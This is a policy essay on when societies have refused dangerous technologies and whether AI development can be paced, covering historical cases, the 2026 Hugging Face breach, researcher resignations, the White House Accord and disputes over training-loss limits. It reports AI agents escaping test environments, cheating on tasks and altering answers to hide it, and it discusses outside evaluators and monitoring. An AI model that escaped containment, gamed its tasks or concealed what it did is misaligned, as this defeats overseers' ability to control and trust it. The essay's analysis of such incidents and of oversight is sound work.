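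| Recombinant DNA | Seven months, as intended | Small | Moderate; scientists publish | Other experiments | Laboratory staff, then the public | Few laboratories |
| Biological weapons | United States 57 years; Soviet Union never stopped | Small for a nuclear power | Low | Nuclear weapons | Enemy populations and people near laboratories | Nearly all countries |
| Atomic and hydrogen bombs | No refusal | Possibly decisive | Low during development | None that officials thought adequate | Enemy cities, later everyone | One, then two |

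Lasting refusal was most consistently associated with the availability of substitutes. People could fly on a 747, eat ordinary bread, or run their factories on imported electricity. Low gains from adopting a technology while others refused it also mattered, because they made cheating less attractive and a rival's cheating easier to tolerate.

Visibility seems to have mattered less on its own. Germ weapons are far easier to hide than nuclear power stations, and the Soviet Union hid its own for years. The United States still kept to its refusal of germ weapons, because it had little to gain from them. Visibility is probably essential only when a secret violator could gain a great deal. The number of actors has no clear link to refusal. Dozens of countries have avoided cloning people, while two were enough for a race to the hydrogen bomb.

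In most of these cases, a society could also protect itself by acting alone. Congress could spare Americans from sonic booms regardless of what Britain and France built. European governments could keep modified crops out of most of their fields, and Austria could rule out a meltdown at Zwentendorf. In terms of the earlier example of two competing developers, restraint was worthwhile even if the rival didn't join in. This was much less true of biological weapons, because giving up your own doesn't protect you from an enemy's, but the nuclear deterrent provided that protection instead.

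Seven cases are too few to separate the effects of this many features, though. Lasting refusals generally involved technologies that had a substitute and offered only a small gain, so we can't tell whether either condition would have been enough alone.

### The trouble with lists of refusals

Refusals are easy to find when one looks for them. Grace lists nuclear power, fracking, geoengineering and human cloning among the valuable technologies that people have slowed down out of caution. A less familiar example is vaccines against strep A, a bacterial infection that kills about 500,000 people a year. The American drug regulator banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. Grace concludes that restraint is common and that economic pressure is weaker than people assume.

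*Paths Untaken* (Maas, 2022) collects more unusual examples of refused technologies, including firearms, which Japan banned for 250 years, weather control, and Edward Teller's plans for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Around 1990 the Pentagon's research agency cancelled a ten-year program to develop "machines that think". Maas warns that we probably undercount refusals, because people remember the weapons that countries built better than the ones they abandoned. People may also assume afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have worked.

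Both lists are useful evidence that technology can be stopped, but many of their entries aren't refusals in the sense used here. Maas includes delays caused by infighting, cost and failure to notice an opportunity, and acknowledges that motives are hard to separate. In the Pentagon program, for example, the agency moved the money to more practical computing, so the case is little help in judging whether officials would stop AI because it was dangerous. AI Impacts is more careful, separating three cases it has investigated (nuclear power, geoengineering and deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines) from a longer list of merely plausible ones. Even for those three, its biggest doubt is who was really tempted to use the technology. Society might have gained trillions of dollars from faster Covid vaccines, but it isn't clear that Pfizer would have.

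A list of refusals also leaves out the times when people called for restraint and lost, as Oppenheimer's committee did. In the 1970s, critics of IVF wanted to stop research that has since led to millions of births. To know how often refusal succeeds, we would need to count all the attempts.

Nuclear weapons are one of the few technologies for which researchers have tried to count how often countries refused. Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 weapons programs that countries undertook or considered, and says that most were abandoned. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, and South Africa built some and gave them up, so about 70% of the countries stopped before they had a weapon. But many of them had an ally with nuclear weapons to protect them, so this is another case where a substitute was available. A 70% refusal rate would also be too low for a technology that endangered everyone if even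 one country had it.

### How AI compares

Frontier AI has some of the features that helped past refusals. A handful of companies, mostly in two countries, build the most capable models, and they need data centres so large that researchers can study them from satellite images. Maas listed public aversion among the conditions for restraint that seemed weak or absent for AI in 2022, but by late 2026 almost two-thirds of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

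AI differs most clearly from the technologies societies have refused in how much money is at stake. If Anthropic is worth $2 trillion and its owners expect a return of 10% a year, they expect to gain about $200 billion a year. That is between 20 and 200 times what AI Impacts thinks countries lost each year by turning away from nuclear power. The benefits of cleaner air were also spread across whole populations, while much of the gain from AI goes to companies that can lobby to keep it. Maas adds that it was easier to abandon technologies with a long and uncertain path to any profitable product. AI companies sell products at each stage of development.

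A country that refused AI on its own would also get less protection than Austria did. Even if it kept chatbots out of its schools, a foreign system that escaped human control could still harm its citizens. Refusing would reduce that danger only by removing the country's own contribution to it or by persuading others to follow.

Violations of a ban on dangerous AI would be harder to spot than violations of a ban on nuclear reactors. AI Impacts notes that anyone can recognise a nuclear plant under construction, while a data centre training a dangerous model may look the same as one updating a search engine. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which favours a worldwide halt, acknowledges that this may call for more monitoring than other technologies have needed, and that there is no perfect historical precedent. It offers a partial precedent in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty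 that phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, although manufacturers of those chemicals could develop and sell replacements.

AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* responds to critics who fear that enforcing a long ban on AI would take a global police state. It correctly notes that lasting limits on other technologies haven't required one, but those limits could tolerate some violations. Two gene-edited babies didn't endanger the rest of humanity, and the risk from nuclear power grows roughly with the number of plants. A single uncontrolled superintelligence, however, might cause a global disaster. Suppose ten developers are under a ban and each has a 1% chance per year of secretly breaking it. That is excellent compliance by ordinary standards, yet the chance of at least one violation over ten years is about 63%.

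Whether AI has a substitute depends on how much of it a society refuses. Nothing obvious could replace AI as a whole, now that so many people and businesses use it. If a society gave up only superintelligence, existing AI could be the substitute, as the 747 was for supersonic airliners, and might still cure diseases and make people richer. Existing AI wouldn't satisfy companies and governments that want superintelligence for its own sake or for military power. But refusing only superintelligence looks much more like the refusals that lasted than refusing all AI does.

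The speed of AI development may be the hardest difference to overcome. Germany took twelve years to close its reactors after Fukushima, and the delay caused no irreversible loss. AI companies release new models every few months, while public opinion tends to move slowly. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to do so. It argues that they may need to restrain even systems too weak to cause a catastrophe themselves, if those systems can speed up the development of ones that could.

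Societies that act early may refuse a technology before they understand it. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a society that learns about a technology both by developing it and by waiting. Development is risky because it can't be undone, while restraint keeps open the option of halting later. The paper considers a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems hadn't caused significant harm and had taught people a great deal. The letter's failure to stop anyone is therefore not clearly a loss, though the Hugging Face breach makes the paper's judgment about harm look less certain.

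The case for waiting depends on how much people can learn without building the next system. Suppose a technology has a 10% chance of doing 100 units of harm, and a year's delay does 1 unit of harm. If the year were certain to reveal the danger in time to stop, waiting would avoid 10 units of expected harm. Waiting is still worthwhile as long as the chance of discovering the danger in time, if it exists, is above 10%. The biologists of 1974 could study their bacteria in sealed laboratories. AI developers can study today's models during a pause, but they may not learn from them how a far more capable model would behave.

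## Incidents, norms and beliefs that make people less willing to accept a risk

Public opinion usually changes slowly, but a visible accident can speed it up. People also become less willing to accept a risk when the activity behind it comes to seem shameful, or when they start to believe the activity can be stopped. There was a visible AI accident in 2026, but it is less clear that building AI has come to seem shameful or that more people now think it can be stopped.

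### Accidents that change policy

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for an accident that pushes a neglected problem up the agenda. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland defined it as an event that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of worse harm, and affects a particular place or community. The public and policymakers must also learn of it at almost the same time. The timing matters because groups that favor the status quo can often keep a problem quiet, and they lose that advantage when the event takes everyone by surprise.

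Congress failed for more than a decade to agree on who should pay for oil spills, then passed a law the year after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in March 1989.

The main criticism of the theory is that focusing events are much easier to recognise afterwards than in advance. In December 2012 a gunman killed twenty children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. The shooting fitted Birkland's definition of a focusing event, yet four months later the Senate rejected wider background checks for gun buyers. If only accidents that led to new laws count as focusing events, the theory can't be proved wrong. Birkland's work suggests in answer that an accident creates an opportunity, but somebody has to be ready to use it. Earthquakes led Congress to discuss prevention more than hurricanes did, partly because earthquake scientists and engineers were organised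 and had proposals.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026 that its models had caused the breach at Hugging Face. A day earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), it had described a separate incident in which an unreleased model escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. In September, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped lead to modern AI, briefed the UN Security Council on the summer's incidents. He said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* that the agents had escaped "to cheat on assigned tasks" and changed their answers to hide it.

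The breach met most of Birkland's conditions. It was sudden, possibly the first of its kind, and suggested that worse could happen. But it killed nobody, and no injured community went to Washington to demand a law. Its most obvious victim was a company whose chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation.

People also drew different lessons from it. Delangue said it proved that AI safety needs openness and "broad access to AI for every defender". OpenAI argued that models good at hacking could find weaknesses before attackers do. Only Amodei's lesson was a reason to slow down. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet (The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*).

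An accident can change people's minds about a risk even if it hurts no one. Paul Slovic argued in *Perception of Risk* (1987) that a train crash may kill many people but cause little alarm, because everyone understands trains, while a small accident in an unfamiliar system can frighten people who take it as a signal of what is coming. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania caused no known deaths, but it did lasting damage to the industry's reputation.

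Some evidence suggests that the events of 2026 worked as a signal. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tracks awareness of extinction risks, asks Americans, without mentioning AI, to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century. In December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, 7% named AI or something close to it. The share rose to 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in August 2026.

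With about 300 people in each survey, a rise from 24% to 34% is unlikely to be chance, though the true change could be from about 3 to 17 points. The respondents came from an online panel, and the Observatory warns that some of them didn't take the questions seriously, so the change between surveys is more informative than either percentage. The rise can't be attributed to the Hugging Face breach, because AI also became much more capable in those eight months.

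### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Attention surged seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, when Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on September 8. Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of data. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that his post passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's post with a similar warning when he left OpenAI in 2024 got 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's when he left Anthropic in February 2026 got about 1 million.

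Coxon's argument wasn't new, so the circumstances probably made the difference. Fortune (2026) suggests that the breach had given people a concrete example of AI doing things that would be crimes if a human did them. Hubinger's quick agreement made it harder to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled employee. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon had also given up his equity to leave, which doesn't fit the theory that such warnings are marketing.

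Luck may also have played a part. Lichtenberg describes what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, and so spread it further. A post can set off a cascade because of when it appeared or who shared it. Cascades amplify true warnings as readily as false ones, so Coxon's sixteenfold lead over Leike in views isn't evidence of which of them had the better case.

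It is harder to establish whether the attention lasted, though after 2023 it didn't. More than 30,000 people had signed a letter asking for a pause, but by March 2026 people had moved on to using AI for work, school and planning birthday parties, according to *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs called this pattern the issue-attention cycle, in which people discover a problem with alarm, realise what solving it would take, and lose interest.

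The alarm of 2026 was still in the news in late autumn. In October, 400 scientists called for an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*), and CBS News gave Bengio's warnings national coverage on November 24. But news coverage reflects what editors think is interesting, and the polls moved much less than the view counts. The share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast was about the same in late September as in February, and the share who expected it to do more harm than good barely changed between March and September.

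One explanation is that most people were already wary, so a warning could make them more alarmed without changing their answer. It could also have made AI a higher priority. In the summer, only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues. Repeating that question a few months after Coxon's post would test the post's effect better than another poll about the pace of AI.

### Jobs and children, or extinction?

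A survey a year earlier had suggested that Coxon's message was the wrong one. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which warnings about AI would make 1,063 Americans most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of fifteen rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling.

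Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups, though they ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons: people push away reminders of their own death, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and engage more with dangers they can connect to their own lives. Parents can more easily imagine losing a child who confided in a chatbot than an AI takeover, which has never happened.

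Respondents had to choose between messages, so some theme had to come last even if every message would move them. The method also records what people say would make them act, and the focus groups give a reason to be cautious about those answers. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. Each theme had only three messages, so a single unpopular line about AI as a therapist pulled down the average for mental health.

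The result conflicts less with the events of autumn 2026 than it seems to. The test measured what would get people to act, which a view count doesn't show, because people can be fascinated by a warning of extinction without writing to a senator. The circumstances had also changed. The respondents in 2025 read an unsigned sentence about a hypothetical danger, but by September 2026 AI agents had broken into a real company, and the warning came from people who built such systems. Under Trippenbach and colleagues' theory, a vivid example would make the danger feel more likely.

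In March 2026, 89 people answered surveys before and after a Harvard event about a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. Afterwards, their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development continued unimpeded was 70% (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). People who attend such an event aren't typical, but some audiences seem willing to engage with the subject at length.

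Americans' actions in 2026 fit the message test fairly well. Their most effective campaign was against data centres, largely over electricity bills and other local effects. According to Data Center Watch, which tracks this opposition, local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of the year (cited in Lichtenberg). Over the summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict new sites.

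The campaigners already had real influence before Coxon's post. Its effect on large AI risk is uncertain, because a company refused permission in one county can often build in another. Their aims also differ from those of people worried about extinction. A data centre with its own power supply and generous payments to the neighbours might satisfy many of the campaigners, even if it was used to train a dangerous model.

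### Making an activity shameful

Fear tends to fade after an accident, but a norm can last for generations. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Nina Tannenwald asks why no country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. Deterrence explains why the United States and the Soviet Union didn't attack each other, but it explains less well why nuclear powers didn't use the bomb against countries that couldn't retaliate in kind, such as Iraq in 1991. Tannenwald argues that using it had become unthinkable for a civilised country.

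The nuclear taboo took time to develop. Protest movements and governments without the bomb spent years insisting that nuclear weapons were different from other weapons. In 1953 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, complained that this was a false distinction and wanted to remove it. Later officials had grown up with the distinction and increasingly took it for granted.

Critics doubt that shame stopped leaders from using the bomb. Leaders may have held back because it was of little use on the battlefield, or because using it would set a precedent that could endanger them later. For *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to consider a war in which the United States could either invade Iran and lose 20,000 soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians. A majority preferred the bomb. The survey suggests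 that the taboo depends less on the public than on the officials who would give the order, among whom it may be stronger.

The campaign against the slave trade is better evidence that a norm can make a country give up something profitable. Quakers and other religious Dissenters led the campaign in Britain, and Parliament banned the trade in 1807 while planters in Cuba and Brazil went on buying enslaved people. In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimate that suppressing the trade cost Britain nearly 2% of national income a year for sixty years. They attribute Britain's willingness to bear this cost largely to the political influence of the Dissenters, whose support governments needed. Britain used treaties, payments and its navy, as well as shame, to press its rivals to give up the trade.

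A taboo on AI would need a clear line. Everyone can recognise a nuclear explosion, and the nuclear taboo covers using nuclear weapons, not owning them. AI becomes more capable gradually, so a developer can always say its next model falls short of superintelligence. It might be easier to shame particular conduct, such as running a dangerous test without monitoring or hiding an incident. The 400 scientists moved in this direction by asking for AI breaches to be made public.

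### When professionals refuse

Shame might first influence the people who build AI, because they value the opinions of colleagues and former teachers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Coxon urged other researchers to think twice about their work. A month later, on October 8, Bengio addressed an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. "If you truly prioritize safety," he wrote, "it is time for you to leave frontier AI companies."

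Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, admits that he spent years avoiding the conclusion that his life's work could do harm. He says he isn't judging researchers who stay, and accepts that they have information and resources that outsiders lack. But he argues that their safety work isn't slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with their company's aim of shipping the next model. Bengio also runs LawZero, a non-profit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and says it needs "people like you". He therefore has an interest in persuading researchers to leave, but he is also offering them another place to work.

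The usual objection to careful people leaving an AI company is that less careful people will replace them. Suppose a company has 100 equally useful safety researchers, who together lower the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10%. If 20 leave and their replacements are three-quarters as effective, the risk rises by half a percentage point. If nobody replaces them, it rises by two points. Leaving is worthwhile only if the warning it sends, or the work those 20 do elsewhere, lowers the risk by more than their departure raises it.

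The objection is weaker for people like Coxon, whose job was to make models more capable. Their departure slows the company down if they are hard to replace and makes little difference if they are easy to replace. *Should I work at a frontier AI lab?*, an essay for software engineers, argues that even people who join to do safety work misunderstand the companies' priorities. Others have chosen to join, including Joe Carlsmith, who had spent years studying the dangers of advanced AI at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He moved to Anthropic to help design its model's character, as he explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025).

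In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026) describes former colleagues who feel trapped between making way for less conscientious people and taking part in enormous harm. Benton took a middle course by leaving for the outside evaluator METR, where a safety researcher can still use their skills and could make the companies' progress more visible to the public. Benton doubts there will be the political will to restrain the companies without that visibility.

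David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, also quit and argued in The Atlantic that AI companies should operate like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

One resignation rarely stops a project. Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, and it continued without him. A large group of researchers leaving an AI company together would be harder to replace. A credible threat to leave might achieve more than leaving, because the company could still act to keep them. That threat will weaken as AI takes over more of the research.

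### The belief that nobody can stop it

Coxon told Time that many colleagues kept working out of a kind of fatalism. He said they had "accepted that the whole race is happening" and tried to make their own part of it as safe as they could. He told Axios that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped justify pushing ahead.

A belief like this can help make itself true. The sociologist Robert Merton called such beliefs self-fulfilling prophecies in 1948, and gave the example of a sound bank that fails because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. The earlier game between two developers shows when this could happen with AI. With the damage from a disaster at 600, a developer should be careful only if it is at least 87% sure that its rival will be. If both developers are 50% sure, both hurry, and each sees the other racing as it feared. If both are 90% sure,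 with the same technology, prize and danger, both are careful, as each expected.

So the fact that companies are racing doesn't prove that they had to. But in the version where the damage is only 200, each developer hurries regardless of what it expects the other to do. Fatalism is then accurate, and more optimism wouldn't change what developers do until somebody changed the payoffs.

There is a serious case that somebody will build superintelligence. The expected profits are enormous, several companies are closely matched, and techniques spread quickly. Inventors have often made the same discovery independently, so stopping one seldom stops the invention. Warnings from Hinton in 2023 and Leike in 2024 didn't noticeably slow the industry.

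But this mostly supports the claim that someone will build it eventually. The case for hurrying today depends on the claim that it will arrive within a few years whatever anyone does, and the evidence for that is much weaker. Frontier models need scarce chips and huge data centres, some of which local campaigners have already delayed. Societies have also abandoned other technologies, though usually less tempting ones. People who want another ten years for safety research don't need to show that anyone can stop AI forever.

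Fatalism is also convenient, because it lets researchers keep interesting, well-paid jobs without feeling responsible for the result. Bengio says that he, similarly, once believed what he needed to believe. A convenient belief can still be true, but its convenience is a reason to examine it more carefully. Bengio notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Security Council "We have a choice in front of us", and complains that the heads of the big companies don't act as if they believed it.

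The direct evidence that fatalism keeps the race going is mostly testimony from people who have left, and those who stayed might describe their reasons differently. A change of mood also would not be enough by itself. If a company is 95% sure that each of its four rivals will be careful, and their choices are independent, it is only about 81% sure that all four will be. To reach 87%, it would need commitments from its rivals that it had good reason to trust.

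## Agreements among AI companies to slow down together

The simplest commitment is a promise to slow down if the other company does. A company risks much less by making this promise than by slowing down alone. In the earlier game between two developers, with the damage from a disaster at 600, a developer that is careful while its rival hurries has an expected payoff of −60. If it has only promised to match its rival, it can hurry too, which raises its expected payoff to −15. When both are careful, neither gains by breaking the promise, so companies in an assurance game like this one have good reason to keep it as long as each can see what the other is doing.

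If the damage is only 200, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and breaking the promise yields 70 instead of 45. The promise can still hold if cheating is caught quickly. Suppose the contest lasts a year, the payoffs build up evenly, and the honest developer starts hurrying as soon as it discovers the cheating. The cheating developer then gains at a rate of 70 a year until it is caught and 25 a year afterwards, so it is better off cheating only if it stays hidden for more than about five months.

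A conditional promise to slow down therefore needs a shared measure of pace and proof that each side is slowing down. It also has to cover every serious competitor. If each system is a separate danger, four of five developers can remove much of the risk by slowing down. But if the outcome depends on which superintelligence is built first, their slowdown mainly gives the fifth developer a better chance of building it.

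### The calls to slow down

Anthropic raised the idea of a joint slowdown on June 4, 2026. It said that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's new code and that AI might soon be able to design its own successors. It therefore wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced models. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic gave few details but said that all the leading developers would have to take part and would need a credible way to show they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine there was "zero chance" of a slowdown because "Elon Musk would never slow down".

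On July 28, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause. The signers also left open when the tools should be used.

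Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)). So the letter is weak evidence of what employees would do against their employers' wishes. It is better evidence that the companies wanted some way to slow down together, or at least wanted people to think so.

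Dario Amodei went further on September 12, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies had to slow the improvement of their models now. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, and that the Hugging Face breach had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do.

The essay's first step is for every frontier developer to host embedded evaluators, who would check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training methods as well as its finished products. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step whatever its rivals did. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". The third step would extend the effort to authoritarian governments.

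Musk quickly replied that "Dario is right", and Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier", Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also agreed. Musk's company SpaceXAI competes with Anthropic and also rents data centre capacity to it. His reply contradicted Giansiracusa's prediction about him, although he had so far only stated his agreement and not acted on it.

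Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was the main dissenter. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that he pushed back against a coordinated slowdown, and that some technology leaders objected to the idea that they couldn't make their own products safe. A chief executive who thinks the danger is small, or that his own engineers can handle it, sees a prisoner's dilemma where Amodei sees an assurance game, so no promise from Anthropic would give him a reason to slow down.

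### Why now and not in 2023?

Amodei had not supported the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause. He now wrote that a pause "made little sense back then" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. In his view, the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people in any serious way, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that today's models are an "almost endless gold mine" for safety research, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

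This is a reasonable answer if a pause is useful only for research on models. But companies and governments could also have used the time in 2023 to decide how to measure progress, who should inspect it and how to make a joint slowdown legal. In September 2026 the companies had none of these ready, though Amodei feared a disaster within 6 to 12 months.

Amodei's current position is also narrower than the headlines suggested, since he said that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. In November he added that stopping or pausing AI development was infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Altman said that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", since safety work has significant costs. Nobody can observe how fast a company would otherwise have gone, so a company could make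 this promise, speed up, and still claim to have kept it.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, less than three weeks after Amodei's essay, the companies' leaders met President Trump at the White House to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed the accord, which is voluntary. Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia attended, according to *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026). The companies accepted four layers of oversight, including internal controls, internal and outside audits, and scrutiny by their boards. Altman said they also agreed to establish safety standards and best practices.

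These measures concern how carefully a company works, and a company could adopt all of them without delaying the training of its next model. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord has no legal force, though Open Magazine reports that the White House was considering giving it some.

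The Accord did well on coverage. Zuckerberg, who had rejected a coordinated slowdown two weeks earlier, came to the White House and spoke in favour of several layers of auditing and controls. He could do so because the Accord provided for oversight but let each company set its own pace. Negotiators of voluntary agreements often have to choose between a weak agreement that every competitor will sign and a strong one that only a few will. A conditional promise to slow down needs to be strong and signed by every competitor.

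### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic began its first step in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a consulting firm, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), METR sent six people, who have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools.

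Boero (2026) stressed in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, but Anthropic can require METR to remove confidential information. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. A rival considering a joint slowdown would want to know this, but METR disclosed in the study that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could accelerate other developers.

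Anthropic's explanation is plausible, because rivals in Armstrong and colleagues' model usually take more risk when they know exactly how close they are to each other. METR could still tell each company whether the other has kept its word, since it is also one of the assessors in the program OpenAI announced in November. Google and Meta, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, had let METR examine their best internal models in a pilot that began in February (METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026)).

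Rivals would still have to believe METR. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it isn't, because METR is too small for the job and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Such ties might require an accountant to withdraw from an audit.

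METR's first results partly answer the charge that it is too close to Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. An evaluator beholden to Anthropic would probably have left that out. But METR's candour gives it no authority, and its access still depends on Anthropic's consent.

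### What would they measure?

Someone has to set a limit before evaluators can confirm that a company is keeping to it. Altman has described to OpenAI's staff three proposals that the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*. The article predicted that OpenAI would find out how hard it is to get every developer to agree.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the most concrete proposal on November 22. He based it on log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model fresh from pretraining predicts the next token of text it hasn't seen. If the logarithm is the natural one, as is usual, a score of about 0.69 means the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" when scores fall to roughly 0.68 to 0.7.

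He proposed that developers agree on "common limits", based on this number and other measurements. Nobody would cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone, such as a replacement for the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. This comes close to a proper conditional promise because it defines what to measure and what would allow development to continue, which a six-month pause doesn't.

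Loss per token is hard to compare between companies, though. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word. Suppose two equally good models both have an average loss of 1.4 per word. If the first averages 2 tokens per word and the second 2.5, their losses per token are 0.7 and 0.56, so the second appears to have passed a limit that the first has only just reached. Measuring loss per word or per character would fix this, but the companies would also need to use the same test text. OpenAI used its own private code, which it can hardly give to competitors.

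More seriously, the measure ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that produced much of the progress of recent years. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's pretraining loss also changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If developers had adopted a limit on loss in 2023, it would have missed nearly all the progress OpenAI made in those years.

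Anthropic replied on December 4 by publishing its own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. As Lorica summarises the reply, a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. Companies could also find better ways to train while the limit was in force, then jump ahead when it was lifted.

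Both companies gave up some secrecy by publishing these figures, which a rival can use to judge how far behind it is. But by early December, three months after their chief executives had agreed to slow down, the companies were still discussing what to measure.

### Has the pace fallen?

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November, and the data it published a few days later include a better model that it has kept internal. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. That same month, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were rapidly getting better at the skills used in AI research,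 and that those skills were becoming harder to measure.

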